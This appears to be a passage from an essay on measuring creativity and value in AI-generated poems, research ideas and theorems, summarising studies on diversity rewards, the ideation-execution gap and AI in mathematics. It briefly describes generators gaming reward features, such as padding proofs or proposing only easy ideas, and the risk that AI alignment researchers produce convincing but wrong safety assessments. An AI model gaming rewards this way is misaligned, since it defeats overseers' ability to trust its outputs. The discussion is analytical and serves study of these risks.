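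Other methods reweight training examples or change the reward. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* mentions work by John Joon Young Chung and colleagues that gives unusual answers more weight in training, and creative preference optimisation, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes variants that allow ties, so training doesn't have to rank one of two equally good responses above the other. Typicality bias does the most damage when responses are equally good, and ties address that case.

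A joint reward scores quality and diversity together during reinforcement learning. DARLING, a 2025 method by Tianjian Li and colleagues, multiplies a response's quality by how much it differs from the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose five of six poems are near-copies, each with a quality of 0.8, and the sixth has a quality of 0.7 and a distance of 0.6 from the rest. If diversity is the average distance to the other five poems, each copy has a diversity of 0.12 and a reward of about 0.10. The different poem gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so training makes it more likely. If it later becomes common, its diversity falls and it loses this advantage. This partly solves the problem that a repeated success is no longer new.

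Multiplying distance by quality offers only limited protection against nonsense. If the sixth poem were random words with a distance of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1, it would score 0.09, less than the 0.14 each copy would get. But if the judge mistakenly rated its quality at 0.3, it would score 0.27 and win. Adding a bonus for difference can also hurt in practice, as it did in the Rubric Curriculum RL experiments.

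### Diversity from a set of prompts

Developers can increase diversity without retraining a model. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised embedding-based diversity. With the most effective rewordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, though, so some of the extra diversity may have been in the wording.

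Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, automate the search for such instructions. Their method, SEPO, builds a set of ten system prompts, which are instructions that a model receives before the user's request, and picks one at random for each response. It adds prompts to the set one at a time. From the candidates $I$ whose responses have an estimated quality $\widehat{Q}$ of at least $\tau$, it chooses

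$$I_{k+1} = \underset{I:\ \widehat{Q}(I)\, \geq\, \tau}{\arg\max}\ \min_{J \in A_k} \widehat{D}(I,J)$$

Here $A_k$ contains the $k$ prompts chosen so far and the model's default instruction, and $\widehat{D}$ estimates how differently the model behaves under two prompts. Taking the minimum rather than the average keeps out prompts that repeat an earlier one. The quality requirement plays the same role as the minimal criterion in novelty search. When Chen and colleagues removed their quality checks, quality fell significantly.

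The experiments tested three small open models on four sets of tasks. The table gives average ratings by Gemini 3 Flash on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default instruction | 3.72 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Five responses with probabilities | 2.35 | 2.38 | 3.67 |
| Ten prompts, not optimised | 3.50 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| SEPO | 3.30 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

Much of the improvement came from simply using ten different prompts. Optimising them further increased diversity and novelty but lowered quality by another 0.2 points. The responses with probabilities may have been low in quality because the models were small, since Zhang and colleagues found that the method worked better with larger models.

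The gain in novelty is less impressive than it looks. Chen and colleagues measure novelty against responses that the same model gives under its default instruction, so the default could hardly score above 1. A prompt could score highly by making the model write another model's clichés. The estimate of $\widehat{D}$ also uses only the first 32 tokens of each response, which favours prompts that change how a response begins.

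Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on automatic metrics, and that studies with people could show how readers judge novelty and diversity and how closely the metrics match those judgments. Each reader in such a study would need to see many responses to the same request, because repetition is easy to miss in only a few.

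## Value that can be checked only after use

Readers can judge most of a poem's value by reading it, but a research idea or a new material is valuable only if it works. Anyone who rates one before it is tested is predicting whether it will work. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, calls an idea's value "only weakly observable at the moment it is proposed", because it depends on experiments nobody has run yet.

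### Utility times learning

In 2019 Tsao, Ting and Johnson, of Sandia National Laboratories, built the trial into the definition of creativity. People start with a belief about how useful an idea will be, which has an average $\bar u_0$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_0$ that shows how unsure they are. Someone tries the idea, and the belief changes to $\bar u_1$ and $\sigma_1$. The creative outcome is the utility after the trial multiplied by the learning:

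$$c = u \cdot l$$

Learning is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs. Itti and Baldi measured surprise in the same way, but here the beliefs concern only usefulness. If both follow a normal distribution, then

$$l = \ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1} - \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + (\bar u_1 - \bar u_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

The change in expected utility is squared, while the fall in uncertainty enters mainly as a logarithm, so a rough experiment that overturns an opinion is usually more informative than a careful one that confirms it. The table shows three hypothetical ideas, each with the standard deviation falling from 0.2 to 0.05.

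| Idea | Utility expected | Utility found | Learning | Creative outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| Unexpected success | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.42 | 4.33 |
| Unexpected failure | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5.42 | 1.08 |

Tsao and colleagues count only unexpected successes as creative. Their examples include continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 and other scientists disbelieved for decades. The formula doesn't quite enforce this rule, since an unexpected failure scores higher than an expected success. Learning has no upper limit, so a large surprise can make up for low utility. Anyone using the formula as a score would probably also want to set a minimum utility.

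The score handles noise well. Everyone expects random words to be useless, and they are, so both factors are close to zero. But nobody can calculate the score until someone has tried the idea, and it requires a record of what people believed beforehand. If the trial leaves people nearly as unsure as before, their best guess may still rank a useful idea below a useless one.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

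Chenglei Si and colleagues collected both kinds of judgment on the same research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing where they came from.

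The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could be due to chance. The human ideas were probably not the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers thought of theirs on the spot.

The reviewers also often disagreed with one another. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves and used one half to pick out the top and bottom quarter of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Overall scores correlated at 0.73 with novelty and only 0.10 with feasibility, so reviewers seem to have paid little attention to whether anyone could carry out the idea.

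Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. The participants chose topics, and the experimenters assigned ideas at random within them. They had three months, spent about 103 hours each on average, and wrote short papers. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the results blind.

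| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. After the trial, the human ideas scored higher on all four, but none of these differences was statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas were initially overrated, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better. For most measures, an idea's score before the trial correlated only weakly with its score afterwards.

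The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the trial, they often assumed the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they could see the results and noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. For six AI ideas, the participants also replaced a planned human-rater study with automatic evaluation to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

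Novelty scores fell too, which is odd because running an experiment doesn't change which earlier papers exist. Perhaps the finished papers made it easier to see how ordinary some methods were, or the first reviewers were partly rating how promising the ideas sounded.

Some of the drop may be due to chance. Among the 43 ideas, the AI ones began 1.17 points ahead on expected effectiveness, but across the whole 2024 study their lead was only 0.4 to 0.5. The AI ideas in the experiment seem to have had unusually generous ratings, which would tend to fall on any second review. If both groups had started from their averages in the larger study, the difference between the two drops in effectiveness would still have been large, at 1.0 to 1.1 points instead of 1.83.

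The ideas were all about prompting and came from a 2024 model, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. No direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest work from 2026, *The Ideation Bottleneck*, compares economics papers by AI and by people, and attributes 29% of the difference in quality to execution and the rest to the ideas. Like Si and colleagues, it identifies the ideas as a weak point, but it doesn't test whether anyone could have seen that weakness in advance.

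### Early and late citations

Scientists often judge whether an idea was useful by counting citations, which take years to accumulate. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied this delay in a 2017 paper, using all the research articles from 2001 in the Web of Science, a large citation database. They called a paper novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of less closely related journals.

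According to an article on Social Science Space, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of becoming a "big hit", meaning one of the 1% most cited papers in their field and year. Their citation counts also varied 15% more, so novelty was riskier. Even so, only about 1.4% of highly novel papers would be big hits.

The advantage took time to appear. According to the researchers' summary on VoxEU, an economics website, highly novel papers were significantly more likely to be big hits from the fourth year after publication. Moderately novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be top-cited in the first few years, and became more likely only when citations were counted over at least nine years. The usual indicators cover two or three years, and in LSE's *Bias against novelty in science* (2016), the researchers warn that funders who rely on them may discourage novel work. In the terms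 of Tsao and colleagues, a two-year count is a bad test because it can rank two papers in the wrong order.

Citations don't measure value, however long one waits. A citation shows that another author mentioned a paper, perhaps to criticise it or out of habit. An engineer who uses a result without publishing adds nothing to the count, and neither does a student who finally understands a subject. The study also covers only published papers. If evaluators mark down the most novel proposals, as they did in Boudreau and colleagues' grant competition, some ideas that would have had the longest delays may never have become papers.

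### Correct proofs and worthwhile theorems

In mathematics, correctness is unusually easy to separate from worth. A program can check a formal proof line by line, so there is no need to wait to find out whether a theorem is true. The check does not show whether the theorem was worth proving, which is why AM and HR needed their own measures of interest.

That difference became a public dispute in 2026. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

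Their argument is close to Goodhart's law. People usually had to develop new ideas to solve a famous problem. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying those ideas and connecting them to older ones, until students could learn them from a textbook. A solution was therefore a reliable sign of progress in understanding. It may stop being one if a company's model can produce solutions quickly and nobody does the work of simplifying and connecting the ideas. Tao and the other signatories fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could even "destroy fertile ground", since people develop ideas and train students by working on open problems.

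In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) gives an example of that kind of learning. At about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials. Even so, Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, refused to sign. He argues that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. He counts himself among those whose temperament the declaration might treat as wrong.

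Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians already build on theorems they do not fully understand, and thinks useful truths are worth having even if nobody understands them. In the other response, Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than output but notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for publications and citations. He argues that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at what those institutions reward.

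Nguyen seems right that a solved problem can have value in itself. If an engineer needs to know whether a method always works, a checked proof is useful immediately, even if it is obscure. But few people have a practical use for the answers to most famous problems. Much of the value of those solutions lies in their methods, which become valuable when other people learn and use them. A benchmark that counts solved problems gives full credit before anyone does, even if nobody ever will. The signatories' more serious warning, that AI solutions will damage the field, is itself a forecast that can't be checked yet.

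### Learning what mathematicians find interesting

One way to try to avoid the wait is to learn from past choices. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) does this with Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file, curators list some as important, and some have names such as "Fermat's little theorem". Gangloff trained a simple statistical model to predict these choices from features such as statement length, proof length and the range of subfields the proof draws on.

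The table shows how often each method gave a higher score to a theorem that people had singled out than to one from the same subfield that they had not. Guessing would give 50%.

| Predictor | Main results | Listed theorems | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use in other proofs | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| Features known once the theorem is proved | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Language-model judge, statement only | 76% | 81% | 77% |
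| Features and judge together | 81% | 87% | 84% |

People's choices were largely predictable from the theorem and its proof, and adding later use to the other features did not improve the predictions. This seems to count against the idea that value appears only after use. A single set of weights predicted all three kinds of choice nearly as well as separate weights did, which suggests that people applied a shared standard to all three.

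But a theorem can be singled out without being valuable. A contributor who marks a main result when writing the file is also judging it early, so the model may partly predict one first impression from another. "Use" here means use in Mathlib's own proofs, which leaves out teaching, applications and new questions. Somebody also thought every theorem in the library was worth adding. A program that generates theorems freely would produce many that nobody would have considered, and the weights might not hold for those.

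The features would also be easy to exploit if used as a reward. The model gives higher scores to theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, so a generator could raise its score by padding its proofs. Gangloff's results support using the features to sort theorems that people have written, which is much safer than training a generator to score well on them.

A language-model judge has its own bias. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people recruited online to rate competition problems for interest and difficulty after thinking for at least a minute. Many models' average interest ratings matched people's fairly well. But difficulty explained about 47% of the variation in interest for a typical person, and about 90% or more for the reasoning models. A generator trained on such a model's ratings might learn to write hard problems whether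 or not people wanted to solve them. The study used only 18 problems, two of them controls, so these figures could change with a wider selection.

### Research that nobody can safely try out

Some research can't be tested conclusively because the test would be too dangerous. One example is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some developers hope to have AI do much of this research. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out that nobody can put an advanced system in a position to cause serious harm just to see whether it does. Researchers have to measure proxies such as honesty instead.

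Bowkis and colleagues describe much of this work as "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria and which people misjudge in systematic ways. They argue that AI researchers could therefore produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment without meaning to deceive anyone. If every reviewer tends to make the same mistake, adding reviewers won't reveal it, and the error might not become clear until it causes harm.

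Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. He distinguishes alignment research that people can check through experiments or formal proofs from conceptual work that they can't check this way. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to test and improve methods for evaluating the conceptual work.

There is some evidence for the first step. In a study published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, AI agents looked for ways to reduce failures such as deception, and benchmarks were used to score the results. Their best method for deception beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The second step is harder to support, because people can test a way of evaluating research only on questions whose answers they can eventually check. It might work well on those questions but fail on conceptual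 ones, where nobody would notice.

### The cost of waiting

Feedback from real trials is expensive even when the trials are safe. Si and colleagues paid participants in the 2025 experiment $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 a review. For 43 ideas, that comes to roughly $123,000, or nearly $2,900 an idea, before computing costs. In the 2024 study, a review of a written proposal cost $25. If a training method compares eight outputs in each round, one round of human trials would cost about $23,000 and take three months.

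Success can also be too rare to learn from. If a generator were rewarded only for big hits, and 1.4% of its ideas became hits, about 89% of groups of eight ideas would contain none. In group relative policy optimisation, the usual method for training writing models, a group with equal scores gives the model no learning signal. If success took nine years to measure, the developer would probably have replaced the generator long before the first useful result arrived.

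Automation can shorten the wait to find out whether some ideas work. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a score. In one task, the ideas were ways to train a small language model better within 25 minutes. A search that generated variations on successful ideas found a recipe that reached a target level of performance in 19.7 minutes instead of 35.9, although the best human entry in a public contest took 2.1 minutes.

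Training the idea generator on the same kind of score was less successful. The average score rose, but the best score in each round did not. Versions of two simple changes made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 after 68 rounds. An idea that failed to run scored zero, and complicated ideas probably failed more often, so the generator learned to propose easy ones. Each round could occupy 1,024 GPUs for 25 minutes, so the whole run could take about 29,000 GPU-hours. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas would help larger models, so part of their value remained unknown even after this trial.

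Another option is to train a model to predict the results of trials. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists this as an open problem. Such a model would still produce forecasts, but developers could check them against outcomes if they had the right ones. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a benchmark that estimates an idea's feasibility from the citations of papers related to its steps. Those citations are evidence about the earlier papers, and the new idea may still fail.

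Which ideas a developer tries matters as much as how many. A developer who tests only the ideas with the highest forecasts will find out which forecasts were too high, but not which were too low. Unexpected successes, which Tsao and colleagues consider creative, have low forecasts by definition. Some of the trial budget should therefore go to ideas picked at random, including ones the judge rejected.
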